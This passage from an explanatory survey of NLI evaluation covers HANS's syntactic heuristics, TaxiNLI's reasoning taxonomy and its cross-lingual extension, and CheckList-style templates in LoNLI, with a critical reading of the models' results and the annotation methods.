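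In the second pair, the premise is "The actor and the professor shouted" and the hypothesis is "The professor shouted". The hypothesis is again the last three words of the premise, but this time it follows. A model has to use sentence structure to get both pairs right. A model that relies on the subsequence heuristic gets the second pair right and the first wrong.

### What the first models did

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN uses a grammatical tree of each sentence. BERT, then a leading model, was first trained on a very large amount of other text. The table gives their accuracy on the MNLI test set and on HANS, in percent.

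| Model | MNLI | Heuristic right: lexical / subsequence / constituent | Heuristic wrong: lexical / subsequence / constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

Accuracy on each half of HANS is more informative than overall accuracy. A model that follows the heuristics perfectly gets one half right and the other half wrong, so it scores 50% overall, the same as a model that guesses at random.

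These models answered "entailment" almost every time the hypothesis reused the premise's words. A general preference for "entailment" can't explain this, because a model that always gave that answer could not score 67–84% on MNLI, as these did. But HANS can't always show which of the three heuristics a model follows, since lexical overlap alone would produce errors in all three groups of examples. Decomposable Attention must be following lexical overlap, because it has no information about word order.

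BERT's accuracy varied with sentence structure. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". It scored 39% on conjunctions where the hypothesis did not follow, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists". BERT handled conjunctions less well than the 39% suggests, because it answered "entailment" for 61% of the conjunction pairs where that was wrong and only 77% of those where it was correct.

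HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76%, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%). If they had been following the heuristics, their errors would have been concentrated in the non-entailment pairs, as the models' were. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the models' lopsided errors. The crowd figures exclude 105 of 200 participants, whom McCoy and colleagues discarded for failing simple control questions.

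### Is the problem the data or the architecture?

To test whether the models could do better, McCoy and colleagues retrained them on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples from the same 30 templates, which enlarged the training set by about 8%. BERT and ESIM then scored 99–100% on every part of HANS, and SPINN scored at least 90%. Decomposable Attention reached only 26% on the pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, as expected of a model that doesn't represent word order.

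The other three models could therefore represent the relevant distinctions, but MNLI had not provided enough training signal for using them. BERT's 0% on subject-object swaps supports this conclusion, because BERT had done well in other tests at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Architecture also matters, because SPINN did better than ESIM on some parts of HANS after training on the same MNLI data.

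A model could also reach 100% by memorising the templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the retraining five times, each time leaving out six of the 30 templates and testing the model on those six. Some of BERT's results are below.

| Withheld template | Correct label | MNLI only | With the other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
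| "Probably the artists saw the authors" / "The artists saw the authors" | Non-entailment | 8% | 84% |
| "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" / only the part after "that" | Non-entailment | 22% | 98% |
| "The president remembered that the actors performed" / "The actors performed" | Entailment | 99% | 43% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | Non-entailment | 0% | 0% |
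| "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors" | Entailment | 100% | 0% |

The result for "probably" is a real success because BERT also scored 96% on withheld pairs with words like "certainly", where the hypothesis does follow, so it was distinguishing the two kinds of adverb. The result for "said" is less convincing because BERT's accuracy on "remembered" fell by more than half in the same run, so some of the gain came from answering "non-entailment" more often.

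When all the passive premises in the training data had entailed hypotheses, BERT also predicted "entailment" for passive premises with non-entailed hypotheses, and it made the opposite error when the training passives all had non-entailed hypotheses. It had replaced one heuristic with another, in which a passive premise always goes with the same label.

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, tested the role of the data in the opposite way, by removing non-entailment pairs with high word overlap from MNLI, starting with the highest overlap. Once they had removed enough, most pretrained models fell to about chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop. So the few counterexamples in MNLI do matter, even though they were not enough for McCoy and colleagues' models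 to do well on HANS.

Pretraining also raised BERT's score on HANS from 49.9% to 62.5% when the model was trained on the full MNLI data. Pretraining seems to help a model learn from rare examples, but the model still needs those examples.

### Later fine-tuned models

Tu and colleagues also found that larger models, more pretraining text and longer fine-tuning all help. Their best model, RoBERTa-large, reached 77.1% on HANS in 2020. BERT's accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the training data, while its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth, so researchers who stop training when the MNLI score levels off may stop too early. However, *Generalization in NLI* (2021) found that a medium-sized BERT did no better than a tiny one, and that only larger models improved. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) showed that scores can also differ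 widely between training runs of the same model.

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, used only the lexical overlap part of HANS. After six epochs of training on MNLI, RoBERTa-large scored 99.6% on examples where the heuristic gives the right answer and 92.4% on examples where it gives the wrong one. They describe this part of HANS as practically solved for that model.

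One measure of a model's reliance on the heuristic is its accuracy on pairs where the heuristic is right minus its accuracy on pairs where the heuristic is wrong. This difference can be misleading because it also shrinks when the model gets worse at the first kind of pair. For the smaller BERT-base, it shrank from 93.7 points after one pass to 18.5 after six. Accuracy where the heuristic is wrong rose from 3.6% to 43.5%, but accuracy where it is right fell from 97.3% to 62.0%, so the average of the two rose only from about 50% to 53%. BERT-base was following the heuristic less closely, but it had hardly become better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

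Researchers still use HANS to test models trained on MNLI, as in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026). Some recent HANS scores are for older models. *UNMASK* (2026), for example, reports an overall score of 52.4% for a conventionally fine-tuned BERT. On examples where the heuristics give the wrong answer, BERT scored 9.5% for lexical overlap, 1.4% for subsequence and 5.3% for constituent pairs, much the same pattern as in 2019. The best of the paper's methods for reducing reliance on shallow cues raised BERT's overall score to 65.0%.

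### Prompted models

Size alone did not stop a prompted model from following heuristics that MNLI encourages, even though prompting doesn't require MNLI training. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a 530-billion-parameter model scored 51.6% on HANS with no solved examples in the prompt, 60.0% with one and 73.2% with several.

Yuan and colleagues tested newer models in 2024 on 3,000 HANS pairs per heuristic. These are their results with no solved examples, in percent.

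| Model | Heuristic right: lexical / subsequence / constituent | Heuristic wrong: lexical / subsequence / constituent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97 / 96 / 97 | 100 / 74 / 80 |
| Gemini-Pro | 81 / 89 / 78 | 98 / 49 / 47 |
| Llama 2 13B | 99 / 100 / 96 | 42 / 6 / 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 54 / 58 / 49 | 96 / 74 / 76 |

GPT-4 averages about 90%, and most of its errors are still where the subsequence and constituent heuristics predict them. Llama 2 13B resembles the fine-tuned models of 2019 on those two heuristics. Mistral 7B makes the opposite error, often rejecting hypotheses that do follow. It does poorly on HANS, but these figures give no sign that it follows the heuristics.

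The prompt can also make a model more likely to follow a heuristic. When Yuan and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B three solved MNLI examples, it answered "entailment" for nearly every HANS pair. Its accuracy on the hard pairs, where the heuristics give the wrong answer, fell from 35–54% to below 4%. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on the hard constituent pairs from 80% to 94%, but lowered it on the hard subsequence pairs from 74% to 61%.

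Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, report a HANS score of 82% for GPT-4o with no solved examples. Adding a diagram-like representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised the score to 87%. But it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on MNLI from 91% to 75%, because it made small differences between sentences stand out and led the model to answer "non-entailment" too often. A better HANS score can therefore come from a bias toward "non-entailment", the opposite of the heuristic's bias. The 82% isn't good evidence that GPT-4o is worse than GPT-4, since the two studies used different prompts and selections of pairs.

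Small recent models can still score close to 50% on HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, with solved examples in the prompt. Few HANS scores have been published for the leading models of late 2026, which may score differently from Gemma 3 1B and even GPT-4.

HANS may also be too easy to reveal the remaining weaknesses of strong models, because its sentences average only about nine words. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) instead tested models with questions about sentences with clauses nested inside one another. On hard questions about plausible sentences at the sixth level of complexity, Claude scored 18.0% without extended reasoning and 58.8% with it.

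To study shallow cues in general, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from NLI pairs and measured how much of their above-chance accuracy the models kept. For example, a model that falls from 90% to 60%, where chance is 33%, has kept about 47%. Models that answered directly kept 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on Adversarial NLI, which was designed to make such cues less useful.

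The models might have remembered MNLI from their pretraining data. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs, most of them either in MNLI's style or without its best-known cues. When they removed nouns, all eight language models they tested, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the pairs without those cues. Removing function words such as "not" instead reversed this advantage. Current models can therefore still benefit from cues in the wording of a hypothesis. HANS targets three other heuristics, so a model could avoid all three and still use these cues.

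## How does TaxiNLI sort examples by the reasoning they need?

A model may fail on HANS or on the pun sentences because their wording is unusual. To avoid this problem, Joshi and colleagues took 10,071 pairs from MNLI and had annotators mark which of 15 kinds of reasoning each pair requires. Models trained on MNLI have already seen plenty of similar text, so Joshi and colleagues argue that neither unnatural examples nor a lack of training data can explain a low score in one of the categories.

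TaxiNLI is right about unnatural examples. Its point about training data is weaker because, as it also notes, MNLI has few examples of some kinds of reasoning. A model may do badly on conditionals only because it has seen few of them.

### Choosing the categories

Joshi and colleagues started from a traditional view in which understanding language involves words, sentence structure, meaning and use in context. As *LoNLI* (2021), a later extension of their work, explains, "meaning" was too broad to serve as one category because it covers many forms of reasoning. They therefore used three groups:

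- Linguistic, where the reader needs only the wording of the two texts
- Logical, where the reader has to reason beyond the wording but may not need any outside facts
- Knowledge, where the reader does need outside facts

They then subdivided the groups, keeping categories that don't overlap and that occur often enough in NLI datasets, adding subcategories that earlier work had shown to be necessary, and stopping when the definitions became complicated. In *Analyzing the Effects of Reasoning Types on Cross-Lingual Transfer Performance*, K, Sathe and colleagues (2021) prefer the resulting taxonomy to earlier ones, which they consider often incomplete because researchers had tuned them to error analysis.

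Most of the examples below come from the questionnaire that the annotators used, some of them shortened. The relational example is from MNLI.

| Group | Category | What the label depends on | Premise / hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Lexical | Words added, removed or replaced | Anakin Skywalker was compassionate. / Anakin Skywalker was cruel. | Contradiction |
| Linguistic | Syntactic | Paraphrase, changed structure or ellipsis | Anakin was an excellent pilot. / The piloting skills of Anakin were excellent. | Entailment |
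| Linguistic | Factivity | Something the premise assumes to exist or to have happened | Anakin found the Death Star. / The Death Star exists. | Entailment |
| Logical | Negation | "Not", "never", "hardly" | Laurie has visited Nephi. / Laurie didn't visit Nephi. | Contradiction |
| Logical | Boolean | "And", "or", "both" | Jar Jar and Padme only visited Anakin's house. / Jar Jar didn't visit Anakin's shop. | Entailment |
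| Logical | Quantifier | "Every", "some", "none" | Everyone visited Anakin's home. / Padme didn't visit Anakin's home. | Contradiction |
| Logical | Conditional | Whether a condition holds | Francisco has visited Potsdam, and if he has, Tyrone has visited Pampa. / Tyrone has visited Pampa. | Entailment |
| Logical | Comparative | "Taller", "most", "as tall as" | John is taller than Gordon, and Mitchell is as tall as John. / Gordon is taller than Mitchell. | Contradiction |
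| Logical | Relational | How people or things are related | Actually, my sister wrote a story on it. / My sibling created a story about it. | Entailment |
| Logical | Spatial | Position, direction or distance | Jack was on the right of Jim, and Jim on the right of John. / John was on the left of Jack. | Entailment |
| Logical | Temporal | Dates, durations or the order of events | Jack was in the shop from 8:00 to 10:00. / Jack was in the shop at 9:30. | Entailment |
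| Logical | Causal | Cause, effect or intention | X shot Y. / Y is hurt. | Entailment |
| Logical | Coreference | Which expressions refer to the same thing | Jane didn't visit Janette because she didn't want to speak with her. / Jane didn't want to speak with Janette. | Entailment |
| Knowledge | World | Facts about named things, events or specialist subjects | Barack Obama lived in the White House during 2009–17. / Barack Obama was the President in 2009. | Entailment |
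| Knowledge | Taxonomic | Which class a common noun belongs to | Norman hated all musical instruments. / Norman loves the piano. | Contradiction |

Some of these boundaries are hard to draw. "Sibling" is a more general word for "sister", so the relational pair could also count as lexical or taxonomic. Joshi and colleagues illustrate coreference with an MNLI pair whose premise is about wounds on a man's forearms and body, and whose hypothesis is that a grenade explosion caused them. A reader has to connect "him" in the hypothesis with "his" in the premise, but the pair is neutral because the premise doesn't mention a grenade, so the causal category would fit equally well.

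TaxiNLI leaves out several kinds of reasoning because its categories had to occur often enough. Joshi and colleagues considered a category for mathematical reasoning but, according to *LoNLI*, dropped it because pilot studies found few examples in MNLI. The taxonomy also has no category for implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating it, as "some guests left" suggests that not all did. Its factivity category covers only the part of presupposition that concerns whether something exists or happened. *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* (2021), which later added a "pragmatic" group for presupposition and implicature, observes that most NLI datasets concentrate on deduction and on word and sentence meaning, with only a few recent exceptions. The 15 categories therefore describe what public NLI datasets contain and omit some of the reasoning a competent reader can do.

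### Why a trigger word is not enough

The pair about Lena's brother contains "not" but doesn't belong under negation. To exclude such pairs, Joshi and colleagues asked in their questionnaire only for connectives that "were important for arriving at the answer".

Annotators had to judge which words were important. In one MNLI pair, the premise describes a reagent as "commonly limestone" and the hypothesis has "more often than not limestone". The English annotation marks this pair for negation, even though "more often than not" is an idiom that means "usually". An annotator could defend the choice because a reader has to understand the idiom, but the pair doesn't test whether a model can handle negation.

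A pair can also belong to several categories. To see that Norman can't love the piano if he hates all musical instruments, a reader has to know that a piano is a musical instrument (taxonomic), that "all" leaves no exceptions (quantifier), and that hating rules out loving (lexical). If a model gets this pair wrong, the error counts against all three categories, whichever step caused it.

### From a manual to a questionnaire

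In a pilot study, one annotator labelled roughly 300 MNLI pairs using a manual that defined every category. The annotator took a long time to learn the manual and understood some definitions differently than Joshi and colleagues intended. Neutral pairs were hard to categorise because the premise and hypothesis were sometimes about different topics. Some categories were rare, and the annotator consistently confused others. Joshi and colleagues revised the list of categories and replaced the manual with a branching questionnaire, which two trained annotators used for the full dataset.

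For entailment and contradiction pairs, annotators first judge whether the hypothesis is true, false or impossible to decide. They then record whether that judgment required outside knowledge, and whether it required reasoning or only a knowledge of words and paraphrases. Next they select the specific kinds of reasoning involved, then the logical connectives, and finally the features of the wording. They can choose several answers to most questions.

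Neutral pairs have a separate questionnaire, for which annotators know the label in advance. They answer whether the two sentences share a general topic, a subject and an object of discussion, and they assign categories only if the subject is the same. This filters out pairs whose sentences are too unrelated to ask what reasoning connects them. Joshi and colleagues list 3,087 neutral pairs with the same topic, 2,843 with the same object and 877 with the same subject. Annotators were supposed to reach the question about objects only after answering yes about subjects, so the last two figures may be swapped.

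Even with training, the annotators found some cases confusing. If the hypothesis replaced one name with another, they weren't sure whether to choose lexical or coreference. If it replaced 5,000 with 2,000, they hesitated between lexical and quantifier, because they expected "quantifier" to cover numbers. They often marked idioms and metaphors as world knowledge because no other category fit better. Premises from telephone calls were full of "uh" and hard to follow. Joshi and colleagues found that annotators followed the questionnaire too literally until further training sessions encouraged them to generalise.

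### How common the categories are, and how well annotators agree

TaxiNLI's 10,071 pairs come in nearly equal numbers from MNLI's ten genres and have 1.6 categories each on average. The syntactic category applies to 2,877 pairs and the lexical category to 2,724, while the two knowledge categories together cover about 600. Only 19 pairs have the taxonomic label, so a single error changes a model's taxonomic score by more than five percentage points.

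Most categories correlate only weakly with one another, which Joshi and colleagues take as a hint that they may be independent. Boolean tends to occur with quantifier and with comparative. Nearly a quarter of the pairs that combine boolean and quantifier come from telephone calls. Factivity rarely occurs with any other category except world knowledge.

To measure agreement, both annotators labelled the same 600 pairs. Their average Fleiss' kappa was 0.226, near the bottom of the range that many papers call "fair", and the average overlap between their categories was 0.241. Joshi and colleagues call this agreement reasonable for such a complex task.

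If two annotators each mark a category on 20% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.226 means that the second marks about 38% of the pairs the first marked (0.20 + 0.226 × 0.80) and leaves out more than half. By chance, the second would mark 20% of them. This calculation already accounts for how common the category is, which matters because kappa tends to be lower for rare categories.

Annotation errors can distort the score for each category. If annotators assign a category partly at random, it will include pairs that don't need the capability and miss others that do. This moves the category's score towards the model's overall average, so real differences between capabilities may be larger than they look. If annotators instead make consistent errors, such as marking idioms as world knowledge, a category's score may partly measure a different capability.

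### Four models, category by category

Joshi and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on the 7,728 TaxiNLI pairs that come from MNLI's validation sets. They calculated the share of pairs in each category that each model labelled correctly. On the full matched validation set, Naive Bayes, a classifier that ignores word order, scored 51.5%, ESIM 72.3%, BERT-base 84.7% and RoBERTa-large 92.3%.

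Compared with Naive Bayes, BERT improved most on lexical and syntactic pairs. ESIM's gains were similar, and were negligible in some categories, such as relational. ESIM did well on neutral pairs that were assigned no category, which suggests that it could recognise many of the hypotheses the second questionnaire was meant to filter out. RoBERTa improved on Naive Bayes and ESIM by large but uneven margins. Joshi and colleagues describe accuracy as near perfect in some categories, while others remained difficult.

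BERT's estimated accuracy drops noticeably on taxonomic pairs, but this is weak evidence because there are at most 19 such pairs. All four models are also old by late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

Since pairs can have several categories, a low score in one may be due to another that often occurs with it. To separate them, Joshi and colleagues used logistic regression to predict whether BERT would label a pair correctly:

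log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₅x₁₅ + c₁ × premise length + c₂ × hypothesis length

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and each x is 1 if the pair has that category and 0 otherwise. A positive b means BERT is more likely to be right when the category is present, other things being equal. TaxiNLI also uses linear discriminant analysis, a related method that finds the combination of features that best separates correct from incorrect answers.

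Their discussion mixes categories whose coefficients were statistically significant in the regression with others whose coefficients were not.

| Feature of the pair | Significance in the regression | How the discussion describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | p < 0.001 | Strong sign of a correct answer |
| Causal | p < 0.001 | Harder to predict correctly |
| World knowledge | p < 0.001 | Not singled out |
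| Syntactic | p < 0.01 | Strong sign of a correct answer |
| Boolean | p < 0.05 | Not singled out |
| Hypothesis length | p < 0.01 | Sentence length called unimportant |
| Spatial | Not significant | Strong sign of a correct answer |
| Conditional, relational, coreference | Not significant | Harder to predict correctly |

The results for negation and causal reasoning are the best supported. The result for boolean is less certain, because in a regression with 17 features we would expect about one to pass the 0.05 threshold by chance even if none had any effect. The statements about spatial, conditional, relational and coreference pairs could be true, but the regression doesn't establish them. Some of these categories may have too few pairs for the regression to detect a real effect.

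A more serious problem is that the regression leaves out the correct NLI label. Syntactic pairs are almost all entailments, and Joshi and colleagues note that accuracy tends to be high in categories dominated by one label, such as lexical and syntactic. BERT may therefore do well on syntactic pairs because it is good at recognizing paraphrases or because it readily answers "entailment" when two sentences share many words.

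The label could also affect the causal result. Some neutral hypotheses in the dataset add an intention that nobody could verify, for example that a man targeted Roosevelt "in order to gain political favor". Gururangan and colleagues found that adding a purpose was one of the routines crowd workers used to write neutral sentences. If many causal pairs are like this, a low causal score may partly reflect how hard it is to tell neutral from entailment, a distinction people also disagree on. Negation may look easy because "not" often appears in contradictions. Adding the correct label to the regression would have helped test all three explanations.

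### What the layer plots can and can't establish

Joshi and colleagues also examined how BERT and RoBERTa represent the pairs internally after fine-tuning. These models process text in layers, and each layer represents every word as a long list of numbers. For each layer, Joshi and colleagues combined these lists into one list per pair. They then used t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together, to plot the pairs in two dimensions, coloured by category.

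Lexical pairs formed a visible cluster by the second layer in both models. Syntactic pairs and the main kinds of logical reasoning separated around layer 6 in BERT and layer 19 in RoBERTa, at about the same point as the three NLI labels. By the last few layers, most categories had separated. The models were not trained on the categories, so Joshi and colleagues conclude that the models capture information about them implicitly. The researchers suggest that future models could use this information to treat certain pairs differently.

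The plots are weak evidence for that conclusion. Fine-tuning trains a model to separate the three labels, so any category that mostly goes with one label will separate too. In the later layers, the category clusters do correspond closely to the labels, and syntactic pairs lie almost entirely within the entailment cluster. The early lexical cluster may form only because the two sentences in a lexical pair share most of their words. The plots also leave out pairs with more than two categories, and t-SNE can distort distances and cluster sizes.

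A more informative test would be to train a small classifier to predict the category from the model's internal activations, using only pairs with the same NLI label and similar word overlap. Success would show that the activations contain information about the category, but the model might not use that information to choose a label.

### TaxiXNLI and other languages

Multilingual models can often do NLI in languages they haven't been trained on for NLI. K and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on TaxiNLI, asked whether this ability depends on the kind of reasoning involved. They built a dataset called TaxiXNLI by using Microsoft's Bing translator to translate the TaxiNLI pairs into Spanish, French, Russian, Hindi, Arabic, Vietnamese, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu. Each translation kept the categories of the English original.

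This assumes that the translations are good and that a pair needs the same reasoning in every language. To check, native speakers of three languages categorised 200 of the translated pairs again and marked faulty translations.

| Language | Partly faulty | Completely faulty | Accuracy against the English categories | F1 against the English categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 18.4% | 8.9% | 0.81 | 0.22 |
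| Spanish | 38.3% | – | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Swahili | 39.8% | 36.8% | 0.84 | 0.21 |

The accuracy figures greatly overstate how well the annotators agree. The average English pair has only 1.6 of the 15 categories, so an annotator who never marked any category would be right about 89% of the time across the full dataset. F1 is more useful here because it ignores the many cases where both annotators leave a category unmarked, and it is low in all three languages.

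Bad translations explain part of this. They often made the premise and hypothesis seem unrelated, and annotators had instructions not to categorise unrelated neutral pairs. But annotators also disagreed about pairs that were translated well. For "I'm from New York" and "I'm from Texas", the English annotator relied on world knowledge, while the Swahili annotator reasoned that New York is far from Texas and marked the pair as spatial. Both kinds of reasoning lead to the same label, so neither annotator made a mistake. The assumption that a pair requires one particular kind of reasoning is therefore doubtful. *LiTEx* (2025) avoids it by categorising the explanations that annotators write for their labels, so one pair can have different categories for different people.

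Because of the translation errors, K and colleagues also built a smaller diagnostic set of 1,435 pairs from XNLI, an NLI dataset with parallel versions in 15 languages. They marked only a few categories, and 650 pairs had none of them.

They then fine-tuned two models, multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-R, on the English MNLI data and tested them in the other languages. The transfer gap is a model's accuracy in English minus its accuracy in another language. The table gives the gap on the translated pairs, in percentage points, averaged over the nine languages.

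| Category or group | Pairs | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 2,724 | 20.5 | 12.4 |
| Syntactic | 2,877 | 18.2 | 12.7 |
| Factivity | 1,648 | 18.2 | 11.5 |
| Negation | 1,376 | 18.4 | 8.1 |
| Boolean | 1,601 | 19.7 | 11.3 |
| Quantifier, conditional, comparative | 1,791 | 18.5 | 12.4 |
| Relational, spatial, temporal, coreference | 2,038 | 15.1 | 10.3 |
| Causal | 2,353 | 15.4 | 8.8 |
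| World, taxonomic | 602 | 11.6 | 10.5 |

XLM-R had more pretraining text in each language, and K and colleagues credit this for its smaller gaps. The improvement was largest for negation, at 10.2 points, and smallest for knowledge, at 1.1. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra text.

A small gap also doesn't mean that a model is good at a category, because a model that does poorly in English has less accuracy to lose in translation. Causal pairs have almost as small a gap as negation in XLM-R, yet they were among the hardest for BERT in English.

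Negation transferred well to most languages but badly to Swahili, on both the translated and the diagnostic pairs. K and colleagues point out that many languages have separate words for negation, which a model could learn to match with English "not". Swahili instead builds negation into the verb, so that "I am not singing" is a single word. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and XLM-R also had comparatively little Swahili text to learn from.

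Finally, K and colleagues gave the models a few more training examples from one language and one category at a time. They measured the benefit as relative error reduction:

(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100 − accuracy before)

An increase from 60% to 70%, for example, removes a quarter of the errors. On the translated pairs, the extra training helped in every language for boolean, causal and knowledge pairs, and for the group that includes spatial and temporal reasoning. The benefit for causal pairs was much smaller on the diagnostic set, though that set has only 61 of them, so the estimate is rough. Training on a single category can also teach a model which label is most common in that category, which would help on other pairs from TaxiNLI without improving causal reasoning.

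K and colleagues report that, for negation, the extra training brought the model's representations of English sentences and their translations closer together in seven of the nine languages. In all of these except Swahili, the distance shrank more for at least one other category, so the effect is not specific to negation.

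## How does LoNLI test one capability at a time?

A TaxiNLI pair may require several kinds of reasoning, so when a model gets it wrong we often can't tell which kind caused the error. Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury, two of whom had worked on TaxiNLI, tried to avoid this by creating very simple new pairs, most of which need only one capability. They generated the pairs with CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models. *LoNLI* presents the resulting test suite, which has 363 templates and 363,000 examples in 17 categories.

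### CheckList

Software engineers often test a program as a black box, which means that they give it inputs and check the outputs without looking at the code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed CheckList as a way to do the same with language models. The tester draws up a grid. Its rows are capabilities, such as negation or the order of events, and its columns are three kinds of test:

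- **Minimum functionality tests** are simple examples with known answers. A model that judges sentiment should not call "The food is not poor" negative.
- **Invariance tests** change something irrelevant and check that the answer stays the same. Replacing one city with another should not change the sentiment of a tweet.
- **Directional expectation tests** make a change that should push the answer in a known direction. Adding "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive.

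Testers can generate many examples from one template. In "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", the slots take negations such as "didn't", verbs such as "love" and nouns such as "flight". A program fills in every combination, so 5 negations, 10 verbs and 20 nouns would give 1,000 sentences.

Such tests can expose weaknesses that don't show up in ordinary accuracy. A BERT model trained on film reviews was 91.5% accurate on review sentences that contain negation, but it failed 84.8% of tests like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". The switch from films to airlines may have made these sentences somewhat harder.

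Ribeiro and colleagues also gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to look for bugs in a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked without guidance and found an average of 2.2 significant bugs each. Six who had a list of capabilities found 5.5, and six who had both the list and the template tools found 6.2. The groups were small, but most of the benefit seems to have come from the list, which is some evidence that a taxonomy is useful even before anyone generates examples from it.

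Passing a CheckList test is weaker evidence than failing one. Several commercial models passed a fairness test with sentences like "I am a black woman", but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the models are fair. The tool also works best in English. It can choose between "a" and "an", but *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (2023) explains that it can't make several words in a template agree with one another, as many languages require.

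### From 15 categories to 17

Ribeiro and colleagues tested models on sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension, but not NLI. Their capability list also lacks several kinds of reasoning that NLI needs, such as causal and spatial reasoning. Tarunesh and colleagues therefore started from TaxiNLI's 15 categories. They restored the numerical category that TaxiNLI had dropped, widened factivity into presupposition, and added implicature.

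| New or widened category | Premise | Hypothesis | Intended label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Jeff has two coins and Don has one. | Jeff has more coins than Don. | Entailment |
| Presupposition | Martin has stopped drinking. | Martin used to drink. | Entailment |
| Implicature | Some of the banknotes are crimson. | Not all of the banknotes are crimson. | Entailment |

The implicature label assumes that "some" suggests "not all". In strict logic the pair is neutral.

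### One template, from pattern to score

One Boolean template has the premise "{NAME1} and {NAME2} are from {COUNTRY1} and {COUNTRY2} respectively" and the hypothesis "{NAME1} is from {COUNTRY1}". To label it, a reader has to match the people to the countries in order. The label is entailment whichever names and countries fill the slots, so labeling the template once labels every example made from it.

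A program fills the template's slots to make 1,000 examples, such as the premise "Mary and David are from Canada and Australia respectively" with the hypothesis "Mary is from Canada". A model's score on the template is the percentage of examples it labels correctly. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scores 57.1%.

That number is hard to interpret alone, so Tarunesh and colleagues also wrote variations on the template. The table shows four of them, applied to the premise about Mary and David, with each model's percent accuracy on the whole template. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

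| Hypothesis | Correct label | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary is from Canada. | Entailment | 57.1 | 59.2 | 100.0 |
| Mary is from Australia. | Contradiction | 46.0 | 39.3 | 49.5 |
| Mary is not from Australia. | Entailment | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mary is not from Canada. | Contradiction | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

When the hypothesis contains "not", all three models get every contradiction right and every entailment wrong, as they would if they treated "not" as a sign of contradiction. RoBERTa's perfect score on "Mary is from Canada" overstates its ability, because the model misclassifies about half of the examples with the wrong country. Its 62% average over the four templates doesn't show either problem. As in FraCaS, comparing near-identical problems with different answers provides most of the information.

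### Writing and checking the templates

One of the three researchers wrote the templates and the other two checked them, which took close to 40 hours. For each capability, they listed phenomena to cover, such as relative position, compass directions and distance for spatial reasoning. They then wrote several templates for each phenomenon, varying the number of people, the order of the sentences or the way a number is written.

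LoNLI omits or barely covers phenomena that don't fit into templates. Its causal templates rely on verb pairs such as "teach" and "learn", so that "Fiona taught mathematics to Ruth" entails "Ruth learnt mathematics from Fiona". A model can get this right from the meanings of the two verbs, without inferring what causes what. TaxiNLI's causal category tests something rather different, and its pairs were among the harder ones for BERT, whereas LoNLI's causal pairs are among BERT's better results.

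Some templates also need more than one capability. Deciding which of two cities is nearer takes both spatial and numerical reasoning, and many implicature templates involve quantifiers or numbers.

Two annotators labelled five random examples from each template, 1,815 in all, with a kappa of 0.81. This is higher than the 0.70 for SNLI, as we might expect for such short sentences. The kappa measures only the annotators' agreement with each other, and *LoNLI* gives no overall figure for their agreement with the label assigned to the template.

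The suite has few neutral examples because Tarunesh and colleagues found them hard to generate automatically. A model that rarely answers "neutral" therefore loses little on the overall score. Results on the few neutral templates suggest that this matters. If Philip is more important than Frances and Kevin, nothing follows about which of those two is more important, yet BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa all score 0% on this template. They score below 2% on another neutral template, where the premise is "Ann or Barbara is optimistic" and the hypothesis is "Ann is optimistic".

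### How the models did

Tarunesh and colleagues tested models that were already fine-tuned on MNLI. One RoBERTa model had also been trained on SNLI, Adversarial NLI (ANLI) and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. DeBERTa was then at the top of the GLUE leaderboard.

| Model | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy on the templates |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 82.2% | 54.6% |
| BERT | 84.5% | 59.4% |
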